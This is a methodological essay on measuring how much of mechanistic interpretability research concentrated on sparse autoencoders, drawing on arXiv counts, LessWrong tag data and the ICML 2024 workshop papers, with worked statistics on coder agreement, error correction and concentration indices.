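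The boundary soon stopped making technical sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a popular 2022 guide in which Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited for it as not mechanistic. Activation patching means replacing some of a model's activations and observing how the output changes. They write that by 2024 many of the older language researchers were using the label "mechanistic" themselves, partly because it attracted students and grants.

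This drift can change the SAE share even if nobody changes topic. If established researchers start calling their usual work mechanistic, a total based on the label grows and the SAE share falls. An arXiv share for early 2023 also rests on a small and possibly unusual set of papers because, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023 and rarely used arXiv.

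Some researchers would rather settle the meaning with a definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four criteria, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells them out. An explanation has to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions and identify a continuous causal chain from cause to effect. These criteria are reasonable for explanations but poorly suited to counting papers, because a coder would have to judge whether each paper's explanation succeeds. Much of the work that researchers consider part of the field might fail. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that a similar demand, for a complete causal path from input to output, would exclude most early mechanistic interpretability.

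The broad technical meaning is probably the most practical for a count. A coder can usually apply it from an abstract, and the result doesn't depend on who the authors know or which label is in fashion. A second count, of papers whose authors call them mechanistic, would show how much the choice of definition affects the result. The problem is smaller for the ICML workshop, because the organisers and reviewers already decided what belonged. Elsewhere the boundary is still changing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the field's scope and standards as "still evolving".

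### How existing collections drew their lines

Several people have already collected and sorted papers in this area, though none of them set out to measure the SAE share.

Lamsiyah and colleagues documented their choices most fully. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for terms such as "sparse autoencoders", "dictionary learning" and "activation steering". The search returned 199 records. They merged five pairs that were versions of the same work, then checked the remaining 194 for scope and sources and kept 138. The check removed 29% of the candidates, so a count of raw search results would have been much too high. Their public register includes the selection decisions and the coding guide, so others can dispute individual rulings.

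The register is less suitable for dating the wave. It has 1 study for 2023, 18 for 2024, 53 for 2025 and 66 for 2026, up to a cutoff in October. But Lamsiyah and colleagues date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' paper from September 2023 appears as 2024, and OpenAI's from June 2024 appears as 2025. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. A study of herding needs the date each work first became public, since that's when other researchers could react to it.

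Alice Rigg compiled a public spreadsheet of submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, by searching for keywords and skimming about 4,000 titles. Of the first 97 papers on her list, 17 have "SAE" or "sparse autoencoder" in the title. She marked nine of the 97 as not interpretability, so the share of SAE titles is 17.5% if the total includes those nine and 19.3% if it excludes them.

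Neither figure is the SAE share of interpretability submissions, because her search terms included "sparse" and "sae" but no rival method by name. More of her terms could match an SAE paper than a paper on, say, probing (training a simple classifier to read information from activations). She also put the papers she found more interesting near the top of the list. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, has a similar problem. Its entry criteria name SAEs, transcoders, circuit analysis and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour), while other methods have to qualify under the general term. Search terms for a total should either name no methods or cover rival methods as thoroughly as SAEs.

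Rigg's comments also include information that titles leave out. One of her favourite papers is about bilinear MLPs, a type of network layer. Its title doesn't mention SAEs, but she notes that the paper finds a logical operation on SAE features, which suggests that it belongs at the tool level. Another title describes a "mechanistically interpretable" network for genomics, which she marked as suspect.

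The GitHub reading list *Awesome Interpretability in Large Language Models* (ruizheliUOA, 2024) has 31 entries under the heading "SAE, Dictionary Learning and Superposition". A title search for "SAE" or "sparse autoencoder" would find only 12 of them, and adding "dictionary learning" would raise that to 18. Even *Scaling Monosemanticity* is among the 13 it would still miss.

Counting entries by heading would include several that don't belong in an SAE count, such as the 2022 toy-models paper and a 2020 introduction to circuits, both of which came out before the wave began. It would also miss some relevant papers, because each entry appears under only one heading. The transcoder paper is under general analysis of language models, and a paper that applies SAEs to an image network is under vision. Finally, it would count some papers twice, such as *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic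 Interpretability*, which is listed as both a workshop paper and a preprint.

### Checking and correcting the labels

A written rule still leaves room for judgement, so two people should label the same sample of papers without consulting each other. Raw agreement between them can look better than it is. Suppose each coder marks 30 of 100 papers as SAE work, and 24 of those papers are the same (invented numbers). They agree on these 24 and on the 64 that neither marked, or 88% in all. But two coders who each marked 30% of papers at random would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, takes this into account:

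kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The disagreements are often more useful than the score because they show which part of the labeling rule is unclear. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since both coders may misread the same kind of paper.

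Once the coders have settled their disagreements, the sample can serve as a reference for testing an automated method, such as a keyword search or a language model, on the full record. Sensitivity is the fraction of SAE papers that the method finds, and specificity is the fraction of other papers that it leaves out. The sample has to include papers that the method rejected, because any SAE papers it missed will be among them.

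*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* used a language model to assign its labels. The model was told to judge only from excerpts, ignore the venue and choose the most conservative value when the excerpts were inconclusive. This default would probably raise specificity and lower sensitivity.

With both error rates in hand, a short formula corrects the share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

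Suppose the observed share is 30%, sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.90. The corrected share is 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%. To see why, take 1,000 papers, of which 235 are really SAE work. The method finds about 223 of these and wrongly adds about 77 of the other 765, for a total of 300, or 30%. False alarms far outnumber misses because most of the papers are not SAE work.

For the same reason, specificity deserves most of the checking effort. If sensitivity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would only move to 25%. But if the specificity of 0.90 came from 10 mistakes on only 100 papers, the real error rate could plausibly be as low as 6% or as high as 17%, which would make the corrected share 27% or 17%, respectively.

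Errors also distort trends. With these error rates, a field with no SAE papers would appear to have a share of 10%. If the observed share doubles from 15% to 30%, the corrected share quadruples from 6% to 24%. This assumes constant error rates, which is doubtful because the vocabulary changed. Cunningham and colleagues and *Towards Monosemanticity* both presented SAEs in 2023 as a form of dictionary learning, so a search for "SAE" may work better on later papers. The coders should therefore check a sample from each period separately.

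### Measuring concentration

The SAE share describes only one topic. For the concentration of the field's whole output, economists' Herfindahl index is a simple choice. Give every paper one topic, work out each topic's share, square the shares and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the chance that two papers picked at random, with the same paper allowed twice, are on the same topic. It equals 1 if all the papers are on the same topic. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally popular topics that would give the same H.

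Suppose a field has topic shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, with SAEs at 40% (these shares are invented, as are those in the examples below). H is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.28, and the effective number of topics is about 3.6. If another coder splits the SAE papers into new designs (20%), applications (12%) and evaluation (8%), H falls to 0.18 and the effective number rises to 5.5, so the field looks much less concentrated even though the papers are the same.

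The effect is large in real data too. Lamsiyah and colleagues sort their 138 SAE studies into eight main topics, the largest with 33 studies and the smallest two with 8 each. If these studies were the whole field, it would have one effective topic with "SAE" as a single label, and 6.4 with the eight topics as labels. As a topic grows, people tend to invent finer names for its parts, so labels that follow the field's own vocabulary can hide concentration.

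The remedy is to use the same list of about equally broad topics for every period. Calculating the index with both coarse and fine labels is also worthwhile. If concentration rises under one set and falls under the other, the data are inconclusive.

A topic's share depends on how coders count papers with several topics. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' register, 8 studies have language structure as their main topic, and 15 have it as a main or secondary topic. Counting a paper once under each of its labels would make the shares add up to more than 100%. Coders can instead count only the main topic, or split each paper equally among its labels.

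Small samples make a field look more concentrated than it is. If researchers spread their work evenly over four topics, the true index is 0.25. In a sample of 20 papers, some topics will have more papers than others by chance, and the index will average about 0.29. With 200 papers it averages 0.254. Because the early periods have the fewest papers, an uncorrected index could show concentration falling as the field grew, even if the share of work on each topic stayed the same. Replacing the index H with (N × H − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of papers in the sample, removes this bias.

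The index also doesn't show which topic has the largest share. If SAEs fell from 40% to 20% and probing rose from 20% to 40%, H would still be 0.28, so the SAE share has to appear beside it. Testing for copying requires comparing the observed choices with what independent choices would produce, as the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure from finance does.

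## What arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts show

Nobody appears to have published a monthly or yearly count of SAE papers on arXiv, the largest of the three records, so there is no ready-made figure for their share of interpretability papers there. Existing tallies cover either part of the field's total or part of the SAE work. Alignment Forum posts are a little easier to measure because users tag them by topic and anyone can count the tags. SAE posts on the forum rose steeply until the summer of 2024 and then fell just as steeply, while SAE papers continued to appear.

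### Building a monthly series from arXiv

arXiv files papers under broad subjects such as machine learning and has no category for mechanistic interpretability, so a series has to start from words in titles and abstracts. One search gathers the total. It should combine "mechanistic interpretability" with the names of the field's main methods, rivals as well as SAEs, and a coder then removes whatever doesn't belong. A narrower search within those results finds candidates for SAE work, using phrases such as "sparse autoencoder", "dictionary learning" and "transcoder".

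The total number of papers that mention sparse autoencoders includes some unrelated to interpretability, so the relevant papers need to be counted separately. Engineers used sparse autoencoders for jobs such as detecting faults in machines long before anyone used them to interpret a language model. Searching for the abbreviation is worse, since SAE is also the name of a body that sets standards for cars.

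Each paper then gets the date of its first version, which arXiv keeps. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) describes an SAE that adjusts the number of active features to the complexity of the text. Its first version is dated 24 August 2025 and its third 1 June 2026. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite the conference version, so their survey lists the paper under 2026. If many papers are dated by their conference versions, the wave looks later and longer than it was.

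The first four digits of an arXiv identifier give the year and month of a paper's first version, so thousands of papers are easy to date correctly. It is harder to tell whether the first version mentioned sparse autoencoders, because arXiv's ordinary search uses the current abstract. If someone posted a paper on superposition in early 2023 and added "sparse autoencoder" to the abstract a year later, the search results would make it look like an early SAE paper. The apparent start of the wave of SAE papers depends on only a few of them, so a coder can check their first versions by hand.

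A single month usually has too few papers to interpret its SAE share. Suppose a month has 12 mechanistic interpretability papers, 4 of them on SAEs (invented numbers). The share is 33%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be between 14% and 61%. Combining three such months gives 12 out of 36 and a range of 20% to 50%, which is still wide. It makes sense to collect the data by month, so that it can be compared with the dates of events, and to plot it by quarter.

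### The paper counts that exist

Three published tallies come closest to such a series. Each uses its own counting rule, and none covers all of arXiv.

| Source | What it counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* | Main-track papers at five AI conferences with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" | not given | 13 | 27 | 100 | not given |
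| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science results for "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | not given | not given |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | SAE studies in language processing, by year of the version cited | not given | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 (to 12 October) |

The top two rows are totals and the bottom row is SAE work, but their sources barely overlap, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a meaningful share. Mechanistic interpretability papers roughly doubled at the conferences in 2024 and grew two and a half times in the Web of Science. They then nearly quadrupled at the conferences in 2025. SAE papers at the conferences would have had to grow just as fast to keep their share.

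The total number of papers accepted by the five conferences also grew, but much more slowly, from 12,121 in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability's share therefore rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%. Many other AI topics have also grown fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* tracked 223 topics from 2022, and 30 of them had at least tripled their yearly paper count by 2025. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, went from about 128 in 2022 to 1,696 in 2024. Compared with that, a rise from 27 papers to 100 doesn't need a special explanation.

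The conference total probably leaves out some SAE papers, because software extracted the keywords from titles and, where there were any, from the authors' own keywords. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for example, doesn't mention mechanistic interpretability in its title, so the software would probably not file a paper with that name under the topic unless its authors chose that keyword. A share calculated from this total could therefore miss some of the work it is supposed to measure.

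The Web of Science figures are sensitive to small changes in the search. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning", the number of results for 2024 fell from 23 to 5. They also report that a search on 17 April 2025 found 24 papers in total, but their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35, and they don't explain the difference. They may have run the searches on different days, since databases keep adding old papers for months. Anyone repeating such a count should save the list of results along with the date.

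Other studies of the literature are less helpful. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) uses citations to measure how much interpretability research has influenced language processing, rather than herding, and it came out in June 2024, in the middle of the wave of sparse autoencoder work. It does mention a finding that most of the papers researchers cite are less than five years old, which matters for anyone using citations as a shortcut to measure herding. Reviews also lean towards new work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* covers papers from 2018 onwards but deliberately emphasises 2025 and 2026, so a rise over time in its reference list would partly reflect that choice.

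### What arXiv misses and what it inflates

The most serious gap is work that laboratories publish only on their own websites. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reached arXiv two years late, but much of what Anthropic writes is never meant to become a paper. The team's April 2024 update contains four short pieces on SAEs: how the loss falls as dictionaries grow, a new training recipe, a test of whether features influence the model's behaviour, and a proposal for a different loss. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

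An arXiv count omits Anthropic's training note, which reports that fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training and lists the settings that achieved this. For someone deciding that spring whether to train an SAE, those settings were probably more useful than most papers. Since Anthropic employed about a third of the field and had made scaling SAEs a priority, omitting its work probably makes arXiv's SAE share for 2023 and 2024 too low.

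Adding the missing work by hand is reasonable if the coder lists every laboratory's publications on every interpretability topic. Adding only the famous SAE posts would raise the SAE share. The coder also needs a rule for the four notes, which could count as four publications, as one update, or as nothing because they aren't finished research. Counting the update once, with a tag, seems the best compromise, since four lab-meeting remarks represent less work than four papers.

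Publication delay is a smaller problem on arXiv than at conferences, where the 100 papers for 2025 must include many projects that began in 2024. But even a preprint comes out some time after its authors chose the topic.

Abstracts can also make a method look more popular than it is. Once SAEs were fashionable, researchers had an incentive to mention them even when their results had little to do with SAEs. How often they did so is unknown, but a coder can estimate it by reading a sample of abstracts from each period and applying the coding rule's distinction between using an SAE and mentioning one.

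Suppose a search finds 50 SAE papers in one half-year and 100 in the next (again invented), but 10 of the 50 and 40 of the 100 only mention SAEs. Actual SAE work then grew by 50%, from 40 papers to 60, while the search results doubled. The bias is worst when a topic is most fashionable, which is also when a reader is most likely to suspect herding.

### Counting forum posts by tag

Tags on the forum already sort posts by topic, which leaves the coder less to classify. Each tag's page has a history that lists posts in the order they were tagged. People sometimes tag old posts, so a count should use each post's own date. The name beside each entry is that of the person who applied the tag, who may not have written the post.

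A copy of the Alignment Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page from about 9 May 2024 lists 19 posts tagged over roughly the previous month. Three of them name sparse autoencoders in the title. Eight of the 19 carry the SAE tag on LessWrong, the forum's larger sister site. One of the three posts identified by title lacks that tag, so nine posts in total have the tag or name sparse autoencoders in the title.

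| Rule for SAE work | Posts out of 19 | SAE share |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs named in the title | 3 | 16% |
| SAE tag on LessWrong | 8 | 42% |
| Either | 9 | 47% |

The title rule misses two thirds of the posts that the combined rule finds, including one about transcoders and another about finding features in image models. The 19 posts include the announcement of the ICML workshop and a Google DeepMind progress update split into two posts. Removing the announcement and counting the update once leaves 8 SAE posts out of 17, which is still 47%.

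SAEs made up between two fifths and half of the forum's interpretability posts in April 2024. That share is high, but each post accounts for about five percentage points of it, and three of the nine SAE posts came from one team at Google DeepMind. The month was also unusually busy, with 11 posts under LessWrong's SAE tag compared with only 3 in May. The total includes interpretability posts that aren't mechanistic, so the SAE share of mechanistic work would be somewhat higher.

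Someone with access to the full history could repeat this for every month since 2022. It would take a few days, mostly to decide which posts in the total are mechanistic. Yearly reviews that sort alignment research by agenda, and collections assembled for other purposes, might already provide a total for some years, if they list forum posts and give dates.

### The rise and fall of SAE posts

The SAE posts themselves are easier to track over time. On 24 April 2026, LessWrong's tag page, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, listed 177 posts with dates. One is from December 2022. The figures below are a hand count of the other 176, with the number of posts that had at least 20 points (roughly, net votes from readers) in brackets.

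| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0 | 18 (18) | 18 (11) | 7 (2) |
| April to June | 4 (3) | 24 (18) | 12 (7) | 3 (0), to 24 April |
| July to September | 6 (6) | 39 (29) | 6 (4) | |
| October to December | 9 (7) | 24 (17) | 6 (1) | |

The number of posts fell by 70%, from 105 in the twelve months to the end of March 2025 to 31 in the following twelve months, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Posts with at least 20 points fell by 81%, from 75 to 14, so the decline wasn't just due to beginners losing interest.

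The end of March 2025 is a natural place to divide the series, because on 26 March Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on LessWrong that it was giving SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results. Posts had already fallen from 39 in the summer of 2024 to 18 in the first quarter of 2025. Nearly two thirds of the decline from the peak therefore happened before anyone could have reacted to the announcement, so it cannot have caused most of the fall.

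That argument isn't conclusive, because the summer of 2024 may have been a temporary bump. Without it, the quarterly counts are 24, 24, 18, 12, 6, 6 and 7. The drop from 24 to 18 is small enough to be chance, so the decline could have started in April 2025 after all. With only one summer when posting was at its height, there's no way to tell a seasonal bump from a peak. The safest reading is that the number of posts was probably falling before the announcement and certainly continued to fall after it.

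The tag's reliability is a less serious worry. Its description dates from April 2024 at the latest, so people may have tagged earlier posts afterwards and missed some. They have certainly made mistakes, since the list includes a post called *LLMs are likely not conscious*. Users may also have tagged less carefully as interest faded. If so, the true fall is smaller than 70%, but they would need to have missed more than 70 posts in a year to explain the whole fall.

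The number of SAE posts can fall while their share of interpretability posts stays about the same. If all interpretability posts dropped from 300 to 90 over the same two years (invented totals), the SAE share would have gone from 35% to 34%. Writers may have lost interest in SAEs, in interpretability or in the forum, and telling these apart requires the total number of interpretability posts, which is missing.

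### Papers after March 2025

SAE papers didn't decline in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite at least five SAE preprints first posted in August and September 2026. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, which studies both publicly released and newly trained SAEs, appeared in November 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the number of papers rose or fell. The survey's count for 2026 is already higher than its count for 2025, but some of the 66 studies, like the one by Yao and colleagues, first appeared in 2025. The search for recent work may also have been more thorough. Still, a paper at a 2026 conference has usually been public for less than a year, so most of the 66 probably came out after March 2025, which would be surprising if the number of SAE papers had fallen by anything like 70%.

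Trends in papers and forum posts seem to have diverged, at least for work on language. Papers may still be coming out of projects started when interest in SAEs peaked, though this explanation becomes less plausible by late 2026. Another explanation is that SAE research moved to people who don't post on LessWrong. Many of the 2026 studies come from language processing conferences, whose regular attendees had their own traditions of interpretability research and little reason to write for a forum about AI risk.

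Someone judging herding from the forum alone would see a fashion that collapsed within a year, but from the survey alone they would see a method that kept attracting researchers. The most valuable addition to the evidence would be a monthly count of arXiv papers from 2023 to the end of 2026, dated by first version, which would take only the effort of compiling it.

### Short posts, link posts and prolific authors

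Forum posts range from two-line questions to full papers. Of the 177 posts on the tag page, 19 have an estimated reading time of one minute, and the longest takes 42. Counting posts equally is a defensible way to measure attention, because even a short post shows what its author was thinking about, but it's a poor measure of research effort. Weighting by length would undercount some research, since OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 SAE appears as a one-minute post.

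Another 25 are link posts, which point to a page elsewhere. Nine of them lead to arXiv papers, so adding the two records together would count those papers twice. Others cover work that isn't on arXiv, such as *Towards Monosemanticity*, which has a link post from October 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has no post of its own under the tag, although two people posted comments on it within two weeks of its publication. Excluding link posts, the count still falls by two thirds after March 2025, from 87 posts to 29, so link posts don't explain the decline.

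The tag page names an author for about half of its posts, apparently those with only one. The most frequent of these authors wrote five posts and the next wrote four, far too few for a handful of enthusiasts to account for the totals. The co-authored posts might be more concentrated. A coder would have to open each one to find out, which seems worthwhile because one Google DeepMind team wrote three posts in a single month.

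### One training programme's share of the record

MATS, which trains newcomers to AI safety research under experienced mentors, could have a bigger influence than any individual. In its winter 2023–24 round, 44% of the participants' research was on interpretability. For summer 2024, the organisers planned to cut this to 35% and raise work on overseeing and controlling AI systems from 17% to 27%. Interpretability would remain the largest track, and it was still the most popular subject among 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors.

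These percentages cover all kinds of interpretability, and no breakdown for SAEs has turned up. The summer figure is only a plan. Still, the number of people working on interpretability can rise even as their share falls. By one rough count, mentors in mechanistic interpretability went from about 8 out of 23 to 11 out of 39. If participant numbers grew as fast as mentor numbers, 35% of the bigger programme would be about a third more interpretability researchers than 44% of the smaller one.

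The organisers cut the share to steer newcomers away from the most popular subject while demand for it was still high. For a time, what people worked on depended partly on how many places the programme offered, so we can't tell from a count of posts what they would have chosen freely.

Participants who share a mentor tend to share a topic. One mentor had 10 participants in the winter round, and if that mentor favours SAEs, ten newcomers may start SAE projects within a week of each other. In the data, this looks the same as ten people following a fashion. A summer round would also tend to produce summer posts, which may partly explain why July 2024 was the busiest month on the tag page, with 17 posts.

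There is a standard correction for this kind of clustering. If n posts come in groups of size m, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent posts, where r measures how alike the choices within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). With 40 posts in groups of 5 and r at 0.5, all invented, the result is 40 / 3, or about 13. To use the formula, a coder has to record the mentor or laboratory behind each post. Participants usually thank the programme somewhere in the text, which makes this tedious but possible.

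### Counting one project once

The same project often appears in several records. For example, BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK SAE design that lets some inputs use more features than others as long as the average stays fixed, appeared in a LessWrong post on 20 July 2024, as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that winter, and in an arXiv paper in December. Someone who pooled the records would count this one project three times, across two quarters.

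Double counting raises the SAE share only if SAE projects appear more often than others, which is quite likely because the method is so popular on the forum. As an invented example, suppose 40 SAE projects appear an average of 2.5 times each and 60 other projects appear an average of 1.5 times each. SAE items would then make up 100 of the 190 pooled records, or 53%, although only 40% of the projects are SAE projects.

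A table with one row per project and a column for each place it appeared prevents double counting. Two items belong to the same project if they share an author and report the same main result. A project's date is that of its earliest item. When calculating a share within a single source, such as arXiv, each project that appears there counts once.

Titles alone don't always show whether two items are separate projects. The tag page contains two posts called *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, from December 2024 and February 2025, which are by the same person and clearly belong to one project. Posts on Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, are harder to classify. Noa Nabeshima posted about them on 14 December 2024, and a co-authored post on the same idea followed five days later. A single conference paper in 2025 then used the later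 post's title and included Nabeshima among its authors.

The work of two groups that started separately and later joined forces could be counted as one project or two. For measuring herding, it is better to count two until the groups joined, because each decided separately to work on the idea. The later paper then counts as a continuation of both. In other fields, near-simultaneous discoveries like this one are a common sign that a problem was ready to be solved, so the counting rule should keep them visible.

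Long projects raise the opposite difficulty, because one project can produce several reports. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, but Logan Riggs, a co-author, had announced more than 600 interpretable features in a small language model on LessWrong on 5 July. Dating the project from the paper would put it at least eleven weeks too late, while counting each interim report separately would overstate the number of early adopters. Under the one-row rule, the project counts once, from July at the latest, and a coder who reads the earlier reports might well date it earlier.

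## What the ICML 2024 workshop papers show

The ICML 2024 workshop is the smallest of the three records and should be the easiest to count. One person could read all 93 accepted abstracts in a day or two, but nobody appears to have published a count of the SAE papers. A reading list covering 29 of the accepted papers includes six on SAEs or transcoders, about a fifth. The share across all 93 could be quite different, and even a complete count would measure what reviewers accepted rather than what researchers chose to write.

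### Six papers out of 29

The 29 papers are the ones ruizheliUOA marked as workshop papers in the GitHub reading list. The other 64 have not been counted. Anyone who wants to count the rest can find the papers on OpenReview, the website that handled the submissions, or in ML Anthology, an online archive that lists them under "ICML 2024 Workshops: MI".

| Rule for SAE work | Papers out of 29 | SAE share |
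|---|---|---|
| "Sparse autoencoder" in the title | 3 | 10% |
| SAEs or dictionary learning in the title | 5 | 17% |
| The same, plus transcoders | 6 | 21% |

Four of the six papers are about SAEs or transcoders. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem that nobody knows which features a good SAE should find. They used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. A board position provides a list of things worth representing, such as a knight on F3, so the team could score an SAE against that list. They also proposed a new training technique, which improved both these scores and scores on older metrics.

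*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) compares SAE features with features learned from labelled examples. In the IOI task, a language model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. When Makelov used both kinds of feature to edit the model's behaviour, those from TopK SAEs worked almost as well as those learned from labelled examples. One of the remaining two subject papers proposes a new way to train SAEs, and the other introduces transcoders.

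The other two use SAEs as a tool. One applies them to attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The other, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), applies them to an image network and finds curve detectors that earlier studies of single neurons had missed. That finding is about the network, so the paper belongs at the tool level. But Gorton also concludes that SAEs are valuable for studying such networks, and another coder could reasonably call that the main contribution.

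Two of the six papers mainly test how well SAEs work, which is weak evidence against career incentives as the explanation. Six papers from a hand-picked list can't support a much stronger conclusion.

The 29 papers ruizheliUOA selected are also not enough to determine the SAE share of the whole workshop. That share would be 6% if none of the other 64 papers were on SAEs and 75% if all of them were. Treating the 29 as a random draw from the 93 would narrow the range to roughly 11% to 35%. But ruizheliUOA evidently favoured prominent work, because the 29 include all five prize-winning papers, which would happen in only about one random draw in 440.

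Prominent papers need not be SAE papers, but two of the reading list's four keywords are "sparse-autoencoder" and "dictionary-learning", which suggests a special interest in the topic and a share of SAE papers that is too high. Counting by title lowers the share, because it misses papers that use an SAE without naming it in the title. The workshop marks may also be incomplete, since authors often post the same paper as a preprint.

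Much of the apparent gap between the workshop and the Alignment Forum may come from how SAE work was counted. The workshop's share is a fifth, while 42% of the forum's interpretability posts in April 2024 carried the SAE tag on LessWrong. People who tag a post have usually seen more than its title, so the comparison is unfair to the workshop. By title alone, 16% of the forum posts and 10% of these workshop papers name SAEs, a difference that could easily be chance.

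One of the five prizes went to an SAE paper, by Karvonen and colleagues, which received one of the two honourable mentions. The three cash prizes went to papers on the geometry of concepts, on reading information from activations and on testing claims about circuits. One prize in five is compatible with an underlying SAE share anywhere from about 4% to 62%, so it isn't evidence that the judges favoured SAEs or were tired of them.

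### From accepted papers to submissions

Researchers choose their topics long before review, so submissions are a better record of herding than accepted papers. NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), a copy of the organisers' site for the next edition, lists "140+" submissions for 2024. If there were exactly 140, the organisers accepted 93 (66%), and the other 47 were rejected or withdrawn.

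No public list of those 47 has turned up. On OpenReview, the organisers of each event decide what outsiders can see. The organisers of another workshop that year promised in their *call for papers* (2024) to publish accepted papers unless authors opted out, so even a list of accepted papers can have gaps. The ICLR conference publishes its submissions, so Rigg could use those instead of acceptances.

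Without the list, it is still possible to work out the limits. Suppose 28 of the 93 accepted papers were on SAEs, an invented figure that gives a share of 30%. The SAE share among the 140 submissions is lowest if none of the 47 missing papers were on SAEs, and highest if all of them were:

lowest share = 28 / 140 = 20%

highest share = (28 + 47) / 140 = 54%

The limits are 34 percentage points apart because the workshop did not accept 34% of submissions (47 out of 140). This gap does not depend on how many of the accepted papers were on SAEs. The submission count of "140+" is inexact, which adds a little more uncertainty. With 149 submissions, the limits would be 19% and 56%.

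Neither extreme is plausible, since reviewers would have had to reject only SAE papers or no SAE papers. If they instead accepted 78% of the SAE papers and 62% of the others, 36 of the 140 submissions (26%) were on SAEs. If they accepted 57% and 71%, 49 submissions (35%) were. So if the two acceptance rates were no further apart than in these examples, the share of SAE papers among submissions was within about five points of the 30% among accepted papers.

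It is hard to guess which group had the higher rate. According to the workshop's site (ICML, 2024), reviewers were to judge originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics. The organisers had named SAEs in the call, which should have helped SAE papers on relevance, but reviewers who had already read several of them may have found another one less original.

The organisers could settle the matter without embarrassing anyone by searching the titles and abstracts of all submissions for a fixed set of phrases and publishing two totals, one for accepted papers and one for the rest.

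### What the organisers invited

The call for papers may be a common cause of the workshop's SAE papers. It listed six topics: techniques, exploratory analysis, decoding superposition, applications, scaling and automation, and basic science. SAEs were the only method named under decoding superposition. The organisers also welcomed contributions other than ordinary papers, and gave open-source SAEs as one example.

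In their list of eleven subjects for discussion, the organisers used the phrase "particularly excited" only for dictionary learning. They suggested four kinds of project on it: studying the dictionaries, using them to analyse circuits, using them to understand reward models (which score another model's answers during training), and finding better ways to train them. The list also covered other methods, including five causal intervention techniques, from causal tracing to causal scrubbing.

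The call for papers therefore invited some of the workshop's SAE papers. It could have raised their share by persuading people to start SAE projects or to submit ones they already had. Only new projects would mean that researchers changed what they worked on.

The call for papers probably had more effect on which projects people submitted than on which ones they began. The announcement reached the Alignment Forum between three and seven weeks before the 29 May deadline, which left little time to start a new project. A short paper needed only four pages, so a quick researcher could have started from nothing, but at least some of the accepted SAE work was older. A LessWrong post from 16 January 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, very likely reports an early stage of the attention-layer project. Makelov's paper extends an evaluation method that he and others had already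 published.

If that is right, the share of SAE papers at the workshop overstates how much of the field was working on SAEs. The share also doesn't show that the authors were copying anyone, since a student who had trained SAEs since January could sensibly send her results to a workshop that asked for them.

The organisers cited Bricken and colleagues among the recent successes of dictionary learning, so the autumn 2023 results shaped the spring 2024 call. If the organisers had judged those results for themselves, their opinion was well founded. But anyone who chose SAEs because the call praised them was relying on that opinion rather than on evidence of their own.

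A coder with all 93 papers could estimate the size of the invitation effect by looking for traces of each project from before the announcement, such as a forum post, a preprint or a public code repository. If the SAE share is about the same among projects with and without an early trace, the call probably started few new SAE projects. A much higher share among those without would suggest that it started some, although people who post on forums may leave more traces than others. Comparing the workshop papers with arXiv papers from the same months, using the same coding rule, would help show how much the call influenced where people sent existing work.

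### Papers from May with dates in July

*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared only eight days before the submission deadline, which left time for little more than rewriting an introduction in response. The published texts can suggest more influence, because authors had until 14 July, nearly eight weeks after it appeared, to submit final versions. For example, Makelov's final paper compares TopK SAEs and credits them to OpenAI's work, published in June. Unless Makelov knew of that work early, the comparison must have been added after the May deadline.

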